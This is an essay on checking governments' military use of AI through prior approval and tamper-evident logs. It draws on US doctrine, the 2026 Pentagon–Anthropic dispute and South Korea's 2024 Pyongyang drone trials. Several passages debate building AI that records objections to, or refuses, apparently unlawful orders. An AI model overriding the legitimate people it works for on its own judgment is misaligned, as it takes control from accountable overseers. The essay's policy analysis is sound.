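# Prior approval and tamper-evident records as checks on a state's use of AI

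## State AI, unlawful escalation and the two kinds of check

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, break into foreign computer networks, watch people and plan military operations. State AI means any AI system that a government's military, intelligence or security services use to plan, recommend or carry out actions. The category is wider than "autonomous weapons" and includes software that runs only on servers. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a program which merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

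A state's AI system might carry out an order that a human officer would have resisted, and so start or widen a conflict unlawfully. Unlawful escalation is a use or increase of force, or a provocation, that breaks domestic or international law. There are two broad ways to guard against it. Prior approval is a rule that a named authority must consent before an AI system, an operation or a single action goes ahead. In after-the-fact review, a body that can expose, punish or correct an action examines it once it has happened. Reviewers need evidence to examine, so supporters of review want a record that nobody can alter without detection.

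### When escalation is unlawful

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. The Charter has two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. Customary international law requires that self-defence be necessary and proportionate.

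The self-defence exception is narrower than it looks. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force amount to an armed attack. For example, arming another country's rebels can break the law without giving that country a right to respond with force. States also disagree about how close an attack must be before the intended victim may strike first. A person or machine assessing an order must therefore work out whether an attack is coming, and from whom, before applying the law, often in a hurry.

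The UN Charter already contains both kinds of check. Security Council authorisation is prior approval. A state defending itself can act before getting approval, but must report its measures to the Council immediately.

Domestic law also determines who may give the order. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief, and the two branches have argued over the boundary between these powers ever since. German law requires the Bundestag's consent before soldiers go on an armed mission abroad, except in emergencies. An officer who responds to a real attack without the authority to do so may break domestic law but not international law. Once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict also governs how each side fights, whoever started it, and forbids attacks on civilians.

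### One order, from start to finish

Suppose a defence minister orders a drone strike on a neighbour's coastal radar station, and an AI system plans and flies the mission.

| Stage | In the example | Where a check applies |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The minister orders the strike because, he says, the neighbour is about to attack | A rule may require an outside authority to approve the whole operation |
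| AI's assessment | The system compares that reason with the intelligence and finds a routine naval exercise | The record keeps the data and the conclusion |
| Objection | The system enters a statement that the order appears unlawful, and why | The entry can trigger a demand for approval |
| Override | The minister decides to proceed and enters his name and reason | Last point at which prior approval can stop the launch |
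| Action | The drones take off and fire | A person watching may be able to abort |
| Effect | The station burns and the neighbour's navy returns fire | None: nobody can call the missiles back |
| Review | A parliamentary committee reads the record | After-the-fact review |

An objection is an entry in the record, made by the AI or by an officer. The minister can still override it, but he can no longer say that nobody told him. Although review comes last in the table, its supporters expect the prospect of it to restrain the minister earlier, when he has to sign an override that a committee may one day read.

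Prior approval can come at several points too. A government may approve a system before deployment, an operation before it begins, or each shot. Where there is no time to ask, it can give standing approval in advance for a defined class of actions, such as shooting down incoming missiles. A compromise between the two views is a ratification deadline, which lets the state act without approval but ends that authority if approval doesn't follow within a fixed time.

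Military planners have their own, narrower list of stages. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* describes the model that US joint forces use: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The "assess" stage covers whether the strike had its intended effect, not whether anyone should have ordered it.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A tamper-evident record is a log built so that anyone who checks it properly can detect later changes to its entries, much as a torn foil seal shows that someone has opened a medicine bottle. It does not prevent the changes. A tamper-proof record would, but no log on a state's own computers can be tamper-proof against that state, which can always wipe the disks.

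Outsiders can detect tampering with a log only if they have something to compare it against. Engineers commonly link the entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data, and periodically give an outside party a checkpoint, a short cryptographic summary of the log at that time. If the ministry logs an override on Tuesday and rewrites the entry on Friday, the log will no longer match Wednesday's checkpoint. The mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but it does not restore the original entry.

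All this protects integrity, meaning that entries have not changed since they were made. It does not ensure completeness, which requires that everything that should be in the record is there. If the minister telephones the drone unit and nobody logs the call, every fingerprint will still match.

### An order that nobody refuses

For as long as states have needed people to carry out orders, those people have been an informal check on bad ones. In June 1999, Russian troops reached Pristina airport in Kosovo before NATO's forces did. NATO's supreme commander, Wesley Clark, told the British general on the ground, Mike Jackson, to block the runway. Jackson refused because he feared starting a war with Russia, and the British government backed him. Other people stall or ask for the order in writing. A few leak documents, as Daniel Ellsberg did in 1971 with the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam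 War.

Human refusal is a limited check on escalation, because most soldiers obey most orders and the law requires them to refuse only a few. Obeying orders is no defence for an American soldier if a person of ordinary sense would know the order was unlawful, but that rule works best for plain crimes such as shooting prisoners. Launching an illegal war is the crime of aggression, which the statute of the International Criminal Court limits to people in a position to control or direct what a state does, so the pilot who flies the first sortie is not guilty of it merely for flying. Resistance to escalation has depended on temperament, rank and luck at least as much as on legal duty.

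An obedient AI system removes even that check, because it does not hesitate or contact a journalist. It also lets a few people do what once took a large staff, so fewer people learn of an order in time to object.

But developers can choose how obedient an AI system is. They can train it to refuse, or to record an objection whenever the facts do not fit the stated reason, which a tired officer may not do. According to Bloomberg News, some targeting experts hope for a modest version of this, in which software compares a proposed target with public maps and flags anomalies for a human to review. Such software could be useful in cases like the strike on an elementary school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children and which the Pentagon was investigating in spring 2026.

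If an AI system's limits are designed, someone has to set them, and in 2026 the US government fought over who should with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. AP reported that Anthropic asked for contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. He also sought to label it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

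### The position in the United States

Joint targeting doctrine is the US armed forces' official procedure for deciding what to fire at. The latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon approved a newer edition in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg News reviewed it in June. A new chapter in that edition, on the future of targeting, says that a human currently initiates each action, an arrangement known as "human in the loop". The chapter envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

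The change of wording matters for prior approval. A person who initiates an action approves it by starting it, but a person who monitors an action can at most halt it. The action then goes ahead unless that person intervenes, and the only prior approval may be the general approval somebody gave when switching the system on. The word "monitoring" also does not guarantee a chance to intervene before the missile lands.

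None of this authorises such a system today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The drafters warn against over-reliance on AI output and call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but do not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use. Still, the move towards such systems is clear enough, and senior officers discuss it openly. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, so long as humans can be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend.

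Monitoring also requires people to do it. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of ten officials building AI tools for the Pentagon, some of them for identifying targets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage. The finding is still awkward for a doctrine that relies on people to monitor AI.

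President Donald Trump signed the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It orders the security agencies to adopt AI faster, and readers have interpreted it in opposite ways. The privacy group EPIC titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thought the administration had become more careful, citing the memorandum's testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance.

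Both readings have support in the text, but its safeguards against unlawful escalation are weak. AI systems must operate in accordance with applicable law, but the clause that holds commanders accountable covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but not unlawful force abroad. Systems must also be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor them and "take corrective action as needed", so correction after the event would satisfy the requirement. The published text does not require agencies to log orders, objections or overrides, and its last clause rules out any right enforceable in court.

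The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend. This sensibly prevents a supplier from switching off a tool in the middle of a battle, but it also prevents suppliers from acting as a check on the state's use of AI. Another provision calls for AI that respects the chain of command, defined as the line of people through whom authority runs "to accomplish a lawful objective". Read literally, this definition excludes orders with an unlawful objective, so a system that refused such an order would still be respecting the chain of command. The memorandum does not specify who decides whether an objective is unlawful.

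Neither document appears to have changed by early December 2026. The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but no new text seems to have become public. A governance policy and a classified annex were due at the same time, and the annex could contain rules that outsiders will not see. Congress could legislate, but by mid-November only the House had passed an annual defence bill, and the pending bills expire on 3 January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Pentagon is meanwhile going ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should be able to begin work by 1 October 2027 under a memo of 30 November, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

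### Two measures

A check is useful if it prevents unlawful escalation, but it has a drawback if it delays legitimate defence. In an invented case, a government gives 1,000 orders, five of which are unlawful. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each order and stops four of the five unlawful ones. Nearly all the delay falls on the 995 lawful orders, which she holds up for about 166 hours in total.

Whether those hours matter depends on what the orders were. A ten-minute delay makes little difference to a strike that took a day to plan. If a dozen of the orders were to shoot down missiles four minutes away, approval would come too late for all twelve. The four prevented actions also vary in seriousness, since one may be a leaflet drop and another the first shot of a war.

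In a Pentagon memo signed on 28 September on getting anti-drone systems to troops faster, Hegseth instructed commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo covers fielding equipment and doesn't change the rules for firing it, but it shows that the harm from delay is easier to see than the harm a check prevents. Delays are recorded and anger commanders, while a prevented escalation leaves almost nothing to count. After-the-fact review also comes too late to stop the action under review, so it can only deter that action beforehand or prevent the next one.

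## The drone flights over Pyongyang in 2024 and the trials that followed

In October and November 2024, the South Korean military flew drones over Pyongyang. Two courts have since found that South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, used the flights to try to provoke North Korea so that Yoon could declare martial law. Human officers planned and carried out the operation without AI. Few attempts at unlawful escalation are so fully documented in public. Senior officers objected to the order, the minister overrode them, and people later hid evidence.

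Both courts applied South Korean criminal law, and their findings are not yet final. Yoon denies that the flights had anything to do with martial law, and his lawyer plans to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*.

### The order and the objections

From about May 2024, North Korea sent thousands of balloons carrying rubbish across the border. Yoon had already begun meeting in March with Kim Yong-hyun, military counterintelligence chief Yeo In-hyung and others at a secure government building in Seoul to discuss emergency powers, according to The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper.

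Kim Yong-hyun became defence minister in September and soon told Lieutenant General Lee Seung-o, head of operations at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to send drones into North Korea. Lee objected that circumstances did not justify it, The Dong-A Ilbo reported from the first trial. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and others also kept opposing the flights, but Kim repeatedly ordered that the flights go ahead, according to Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026).

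The Drone Operations Command, which flew the drones, was a year old. The Ministry of National Defense's *드론작전사령부령안* (2023), the draft decree that set it up, placed it directly under the defence minister and left the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to decide where it could operate. The Dong-A Ilbo reported that in this case the unit bypassed the normal chain of command and sent its plan straight to the president's office as a "Report for V", meaning the president.

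Nobody consulted the standing committee of the National Security Council either. The National Security Office, which advises the president, did not receive the usual reports while the operation was being planned or carried out.

### The flights and North Korea's response

The flights began in early October. North Korea accused the South of sending drones over Pyongyang three times that month to drop propaganda leaflets. The minister vaguely denied this, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the accusations (Kim, 2026, *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*, AP). The North published photographs of a crashed drone, and its state television called the flight a provocation that warranted retaliation (Shin, 2026, *Former President Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years for Orchestrating Drone Incursion*). The wreckage resembled a model that the South's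 army had shown in public, according to ABC Color's *Tribunal rebaja a 23 años la condena al expresidente surcoreano* (2026). North Korea also put artillery units near the border on heightened readiness, but no fighting followed. In February 2025 it took its complaint to the United Nations.

In October 2024, officers at the Joint Chiefs warned that more flights could needlessly provoke the North. The minister sent more anyway, into November. The flights continued through the period from 25 October to 17 November, when North Korea launched no balloons.

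The appeal court found that he was also looking for something stronger than drones. He sounded out the general in charge of ground operations, then told the head of operations at the Joint Chiefs to respond to the next balloons by reporting at once that military action was needed, without telling the chairman. This account comes from OhmyNews' *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다"*, the fullest report of the appeal ruling.

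On 12 October Yeo learned that a military drone had come down in Yeoncheon, on the South Korean side of the border. Prosecutors said he identified it as "a friendly drone" and ordered his people to collect the aircraft and the photographs of the crash. The Dong-A Ilbo reported that the first court convicted him of taking part in the cover-up, among other charges.

Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Lawmakers got past the soldiers and police around the National Assembly and voted it down, and it ended after about six hours.

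### The two judgments

Yoon, the minister and Yeo faced charges of "benefiting the enemy", which means harming South Korea's military interests, and of abusing their authority by making soldiers carry out an unlawful operation. Kim Yong-dae, the general who commanded the drone unit, faced charges including abuse of authority and helping to conceal the operation. On 12 June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court found all four guilty on all counts, according to Choi (2026), in *'Deployment of drones over Pyongyang' Yoon Suk-yeol sentenced to 30 years*. On 4 December the Seoul High Court upheld the core of the case and shortened every sentence.

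| Defendant | Post in October 2024 | Prosecutors' request at first trial | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | 30 years | 30 years | 23 years |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 25 years | 30 years | 23 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of military counterintelligence | 15 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Kim Yong-dae | Head of the Drone Operations Command | 5 years | 3 years, suspended | 2 years 6 months, suspended |

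The defence said that the flights were a legitimate response to the balloons. Yoon also said that he had neither ordered nor approved them, and at one point claimed that he had learned of them only after the trial began. These two defences are hard to reconcile. The first court found no credible reason for the minister to have hidden the operation from Yoon, given what the two had been discussing since March.

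The judges rejected the balloon explanation partly because the threat from the balloons had clearly weakened by the autumn, and the flights continued even when there were no balloons. The High Court added that nothing in North Korea's behaviour since the minister took office had warranted a change of policy.

Both courts treated memos on Yeo's phone as important evidence of the operation's purpose. He typed them while the three men were preparing for martial law. In one, he wrote that "an unstable situation must be created". In others, he described using the drone operation to draw a North Korean response and create military tension or a clash. The first court refused to admit a notebook belonging to Noh Sang-won, a former intelligence commander who had helped to plan for martial law, so the convictions did not depend on it.

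The High Court cut the sentences partly because it treated benefiting the enemy and abuse of authority as two legal descriptions of one act. It also narrowed the main offence, ruling that benefiting the enemy requires actual harm to military interests, not just a risk of it (Shin and Lee, *Court cuts Yoon's sentence to 23 years in case over alleged plot*). The judges therefore acquitted the defendants on the part of the charge about danger to South Korean lives and property. They upheld the convictions for wasting military resources and for exposing the drone's specifications and performance to the North when it crashed.

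The judges strongly condemned the attempt to start a clash and said in their sentencing remarks that it had raised the risk of one. But the harm that made the operation a crime was lost equipment, tired units and leaked specifications. The first court refused to give the defendants credit for the fact that no clash occurred, since they had done nothing to prevent one. The High Court counted it as a reason for leniency, according to Kim's broadcast report *'평양 무인기' 2심서 징역 30년→23년 감형*.

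One of the three appeal judges would have dismissed the case altogether. He thought the flights were part of preparing the insurrection for which Yoon had already received a life sentence in February, and that a separate charge therefore prosecuted him twice. The High Court is due to rule on the insurrection sentence in January 2027.

### The falsified records

Two sets of records are at issue, and the courts have reached firmer conclusions about one than the other.

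Prosecutors alleged that a false order passed off a crashed drone as one that had failed to return from training. The June verdict of guilty on all counts would have covered the concealment charges, but in December the High Court overturned some of those convictions for both the minister and Kim Yong-dae. It cleared the minister over the false order because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of it beforehand or contributed to it, according to HeadTopics' *尹석열 전 대통령 항소심 징역 23년 선고…서울고법 무인기 작전 일반이적 무죄*. That page is a machine-made summary of a newspaper report, so its details deserve some caution. If it is right, the acquittal concerns only the minister's role and leaves open whether somebody falsified the record. He remains guilty of taking part in the wider concealment. The trials were mostly closed and neither judgment is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone still stands convicted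 over the false order.

The second set concerns martial law, and the findings are much clearer. South Korean law requires a full cabinet meeting before a president declares it. Yoon called in only a few ministers to make it look as though he had held one. Seven members received no notice, and two more received invitations but did not attend. On 29 April 2026 the High Court found that he had violated the rights of all nine and had falsified documents to hide the lapse, according to Michigan Public's *South Korean court sentences ex-President Yoon to 7 years in prison* (2026). It sentenced him to seven years for this and for resisting arrest. *'평양 무인기' 윤석열 2심서 징역 23년…"계엄 위해 북한 도발 유도"*, from the Korean broadcaster SBS, describes his obstruction sentence as final by December.

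A month after that ruling, a lower court jailed one of Yoon's aides, Kang Ui-gu, for 18 months. He had drawn up martial-law paperwork after the event and added a cover page that the original proclamation lacked, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kang Ui-gu Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months in First Trial*. His offences included breaking the law on presidential records.

### What each side can claim

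Supporters of prior approval can point to the steps that Yoon and his minister skipped, each of which would have shown the plan to people who were not part of it. Waiting for approval would hardly have weakened the country's defence, because no missile was on its way, the minister had weeks between giving the instruction and the first flight, and for part of the operation there were no balloons to respond to.

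But South Korea already had those steps, and the launches went ahead without them. A consultation rule that a minister can ignore is weaker than a rule that keeps the drones on the ground until somebody outside consents. The choice of approver also matters, because approval from within the president's circle may be little more than a formality. Yoon, the commander-in-chief, did approve the operation, and the High Court said that the minister could not have attempted it otherwise. The National Security Council's committee might not have been a much better check, since it consists largely of ministers and advisers whom the president appoints, including the defence minister.

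Supporters of after-the-fact review can cite the sentences. A former head of state received 23 years for misusing his own armed forces, and The Korea Herald noted in June that no former president had previously been convicted of a crime against the state's external security. Investigators also reconstructed the operation without any special log, using phone notes, a plan with a revealing title, the dates of balloon launches and the accounts of officers who had objected.

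The timing is less encouraging, because the first verdict on the drones came about 20 months after the first flight. Yoon's opponents controlled the National Assembly while the drones were flying, but the Defence Ministry still would not admit to the flights. He lost power because he tried to impose martial law and failed. The legislature impeached him within two weeks, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and a rival won the election in June. If martial law had succeeded, or if Yoon had never declared it, there might have been no trial. Review under a successor's government also invites accusations of revenge. Yoon made that accusation in his closing statement to the appeal court, saying he had been indicted because the opposition party he had blamed for paralysing the state now ran the government, according to Pressian's *윤석열, '평양무인기 작전' 2심 징역 23년…1심보다 7년 감형*.

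Officers' reluctance, rather than prior approval or tamper-evident records, seems to have limited the operation at the time. The first court said that flights would have been more frequent and might have ended in a clash if the Joint Chiefs had not suspected the minister's intentions and stalled, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *윤석열 '징역 30년' 중형 선고 이유 보니···"정치적 목적으로 무인기 보내 국민 배반"*. SBS reported that the High Court made much the same point. This is the judges' estimate of what would have happened, but both panels heard the closed evidence.

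An AI system built to record an objection and then obey would leave good evidence for a later trial, but it would not stop or delay any mission.

An AI system that saw only the mission order might not have objected to it. Both courts accepted that Kim Yong-dae, who ran the drone unit, seemed not to have known what the flights were for. The draft decree included psychological warfare among his command's tasks, so a leaflet drop could look routine. To object as Lee did, the system would have needed information about what the North was doing and the minister's stated reason.

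### What a tamper-evident record would have changed

No court considered this question, so the answers are inference.

A log of objections and overrides would have put Lee's objection in writing, followed by the minister's name and reason. If the minister had entered "response to balloons" on 10 November, a reader could have checked the dates and seen that the reason was weak, because North Korea had sent no balloons for two weeks. Prosecutors eventually made that comparison, but a log would have made it possible the same day. It could also have settled whether Yoon knew, if the system had required his written approval. It would not have recorded approval he gave only in conversation at the safe house.

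It is less clear whether a tamper-evident log would have exposed the training story. If the drone command had logged the flight as an operation and given an outsider a checkpoint of the log before the crash, anyone relabelling the flight as training afterwards would have created a mismatch with that checkpoint. But if the command had logged it as training from the start, the hashes would have protected that false entry from alteration, as they would a true one. A log also would not have stopped Yeo's people from collecting a wrecked drone and photographs of it from a field.

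A tamper-evident record would have helped most with the martial-law papers, because such records are good at exposing backdating. The fraud was to produce documents afterwards to suggest a procedure that had not taken place. A checkpoint from the night of 3 December would have shown that the log contained no such documents at the time.

No official system would have captured Yeo's notes, which were private memos on a phone. Yet the courts learned more about the purpose of the flights from them than from any of the official paperwork. A record of orders contains only what people are willing to enter, so investigators would still have needed search warrants and witnesses to learn the motive.

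### The flights over Kaesong

In a smaller case, three men launched drones without permission four times between September 2025 and January 2026 from Ganghwa Island, west of Seoul. Two of them had worked as contract staff in the presidential spokesperson's office under Yoon and later founded a drone company. The drones, which carried very little data, flew over Kaesong and Pyongsan County in North Korea and were meant to return to the South, but two crashed in the North. North Korea published photographs of the wreckage and threatened to punish the South.

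On 16 September 2026 a Seoul court acquitted the men of benefiting the enemy but gave them suspended prison terms of up to eight months for flying drones without reporting it. The court called the flights dangerous because they could have given the North a pretext for provocation. But it found no military harm and thought that one of the former staffers, surnamed Oh, had wanted to help South Korea's military, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Former Yoon staffers not guilty of aiding enemy over Kaesong drone flights*.

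The missing data helped the defendants. North Korea's photographs showed a receiver, a flight controller and a GPS device but no SD card, the removable memory card on which a drone can store its flight history. The judges held that without the card, nobody could reconstruct the actual flight from the controller unless they also had the computer that communicated with the drone. North Korea claimed to have recovered the flight history and video, but it got the launch site wrong, which made the court doubt that it had a card. SBS's *북한에 무인기 날린 대학원생 일반이적죄 무죄…항공안전법만 유죄* states the finding more cautiously, saying that prosecutors had not proved that the drones carried cards.

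The Pyongyang drones, by contrast, stored their flight path and launch position on board, according to HeadTopics. The High Court acquitted the defendants of leaking that information only because it was not convinced they had realised it could leak. The military operation had also passed through a ministry, a command and a president's office, each of which left witnesses or documents. Cryptography can protect a flight history only if it has been stored, and the Kaesong group had no chain of command that could leave witnesses or documents.

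Whatever the men's motive, there was a legitimate reason to leave the memory card out. If the drone came down in the North, the same data an inspector would need to reconstruct the flight would reveal gaps in the South's air defences to the enemy. A military that wanted its drone flights to be reviewable would do better to send the log home by radio and keep as little as possible on the aircraft. The ministry would then hold the only copy, at least until it lodged a checkpoint with someone else.

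## The case for prior approval

Supporters of prior approval argue that when an act could cause harm nobody can repair, the check has to come before the act. A court can imprison a minister afterward, but it cannot revive the people his order killed or stop an enemy from shooting by ruling that the first shot was illegal. The Seoul judges who convicted Yoon were ruling on a provocation that failed, but it might have started a war if North Korea had fired back.

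The speed of AI strengthens this argument. If a staff needs three days to plan a bombing campaign, somebody may have second thoughts in that time. Software might produce the plan in minutes, leaving less time for anyone to reconsider.

AI also works on a larger scale than any official. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) points out that one wicked official can do only limited damage, while a single AI system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The US Senate confirms the heads of departments but not most of their staff, which makes sense when the staff have consciences and careers of their own. If software replaces the staff, he argues, its design matters at least as much as the choice of department head.

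Prior approval also shifts the burden of acting to the government. Under after-the-fact review, a committee or prosecutor has to learn of the action, obtain the evidence and act on it, and the government faces no consequences if they do nothing. An approval rule requires the government to make its case first, and if nobody responds, the drones stay on the ground. The approver can also ask awkward questions while the government still needs approval.

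In the invented case of the radar station, legislators could have examined the planning software before the ministry installed it, they could have voted on the strike, or an officer could have confirmed each drone's target just before it fired. Politicians often don't make clear which kind of approval they mean. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that AI should not authorise major military operations on its own. Bessent had not said whether a human could simply approve the whole operation or a commander would have to confirm every strike when Volny.cz raised the question in a Czech news report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but gave no specific limits on military systems, and neither government has explained how anyone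 would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Approving the system

O'Keefe's proposal, published in May 2026, would have Congress approve particular AI systems somewhat as the Senate confirms senior officials. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", the government functions where AI most threatens the constitutional order and where remedies after the event are weakest. A statute would then ban AI from those functions unless another statute allowed it. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly bars the regular armed forces from enforcing domestic law without express permission.

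Under O'Keefe's proposal, Congress would approve some classes of AI in advance. One candidate is narrow AI, meaning software for a limited task. O'Keefe thinks it is unlikely to displace civil servants in destabilising numbers. Agencies could also develop and test systems for protected uses without prior approval, because otherwise they would have no finished system to show Congress. He would give them a generous budget for this, so that suppliers would build prototypes even though Congress might later reject them.

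An agency that wanted to deploy a system would send Congress a report covering the underlying models, the safeguards and the test results. The report would also specify who could use the system, for what purposes, and which changes the agency could later make on its own. The two sides would negotiate, and Congress might add an expiry date, a requirement for regular reports, or a clause that cancels the approval if the agency breaks any of the conditions. It could let the agency fix security holes but not adapt the software for riskier work.

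Both houses would then vote on an ordinary bill, which would become law if the president signed it or Congress overrode his veto. The approval would cover only that system, and the ban would still apply to all others.

Officials who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who wilfully helped them. O'Keefe's model is the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, but prosecutors appear never to have won a criminal conviction under that act. Federal prosecutors also answer to the president, who can pardon offenders. The penalties might deter suppliers more than officials, because suppliers have shareholders and other customers to consider.

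Congress could instead write detailed rules for government AI and leave agencies to follow them. O'Keefe has argued for such rules and still wants them, but he doubts they are enough. A system trained to obey the law can still exploit loopholes in it. Developers also try to give their models good character, which no statute can define. But legislators can judge a finished system's character from its conduct in tests, much as senators judge a nominee.

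Most of O'Keefe's examples are domestic. He suggests protecting criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. His longest example is a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, looks for crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it against opponents and spare its friends, and the victims would have trouble proving selective prosecution in court.

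A strike on a neighbour's radar station is not on his list. Congress could add foreign targeting or offensive cyber operations, but it would then have to rethink the exemption for narrow AI, because a program that only recommends targets is narrow and puts few civil servants out of work, yet could help start a war.

Approval also comes before anyone knows what orders a system will receive. Even if a planning tool passed every test, the next minister could use it to plan an unlawful strike. Conditions on what the system may be used for and who may use it would help, but only if someone noticed when the ministry broke them.

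### The Pentagon's own review

American autonomous weapons already need approval, but the approvers all work at the Pentagon. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes two rounds of review. Before formal development begins, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon. Before anyone uses it in operations, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment must approve it again.

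Many systems do not need these officials' review. A weapon is exempt if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Certain supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vessels or vehicles against sudden attacks are also exempt, provided that they fire at objects such as missiles rather than at people. That exemption amounts to standing approval. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or software that is not part of a weapon system, so a program that plans a campaign and hands the plan to humans can fall outside it.

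The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an "urgent military need". Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 by requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver, describing the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues note that the act does not require a new notice if the Pentagon extends the waiver. Legislators therefore learn of a waiver after the department has granted it, and may not learn that it has become permanent.

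The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person could meet this requirement without pulling the trigger. According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, they could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

The directive has three weaknesses as a check on unlawful escalation. The under secretaries are political appointees whom the president can dismiss. The reviewers judge a weapon rather than the war in which it will be used. And because the directive is only department policy, the defence secretary can change it without a vote. The rewrite that Trump ordered in June was still not public in early December. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive,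 so some members of Congress may see a new version before the public does.

### Approving the operation

Legislatures have far more experience approving wars than approving software. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament narrowly refused its government's request to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted against military action in Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron dropped the plan even though no statute required him to.

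Such refusals are rare, but a government that expects to lose a vote may drop its plan before anyone hears of it, so their rarity is a poor measure of whether the power works. Researchers have therefore compared countries with strong and weak parliaments. In *Between Military Efficiency and Democratic Legitimacy* (2011), Dirk Peters and Wolfgang Wagner recorded whether governments in 49 democracies needed parliament's consent before sending troops abroad from 1989 to 2004. Some governments needed a vote to deploy troops, while others could do so on their own authority. The survey did not test whether these rules restrained governments.

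Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall (2015) attempted that test in *Bringing Democracy Back In*. They graded the war powers of European parliaments and compared the grades with each country's part in the 2003 Iraq war. Countries whose parliaments had strong powers tended to be less involved. The Iraq war suits the test because it was unpopular across most of Europe, so a parliament that listened to voters had reason to restrain its government.

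The result is suggestive, but it comes from a single war and a small group of countries. Wariness of war may lead a country both to give its parliament a veto and to stay out of Iraq, even if the veto itself had no effect. In Germany, where the Bundestag has strong powers, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder opposed the invasion anyway. His government let German crews fly on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey without asking the Bundestag, and in 2008, five years after the flights, the Constitutional Court ruled that it should have asked. Even a strong approval rule had left room for doubt about which deployments it covered.

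AI could increase the number of military operations that fall outside the rules requiring a legislature's prior approval. Legislatures wrote many of these rules with soldiers in mind, and a drone launched from home or a program that enters a foreign network may put no soldier abroad. A legislature that wants a say over such operations would do better to define them by their likely effect on the other state than by the number of people sent.

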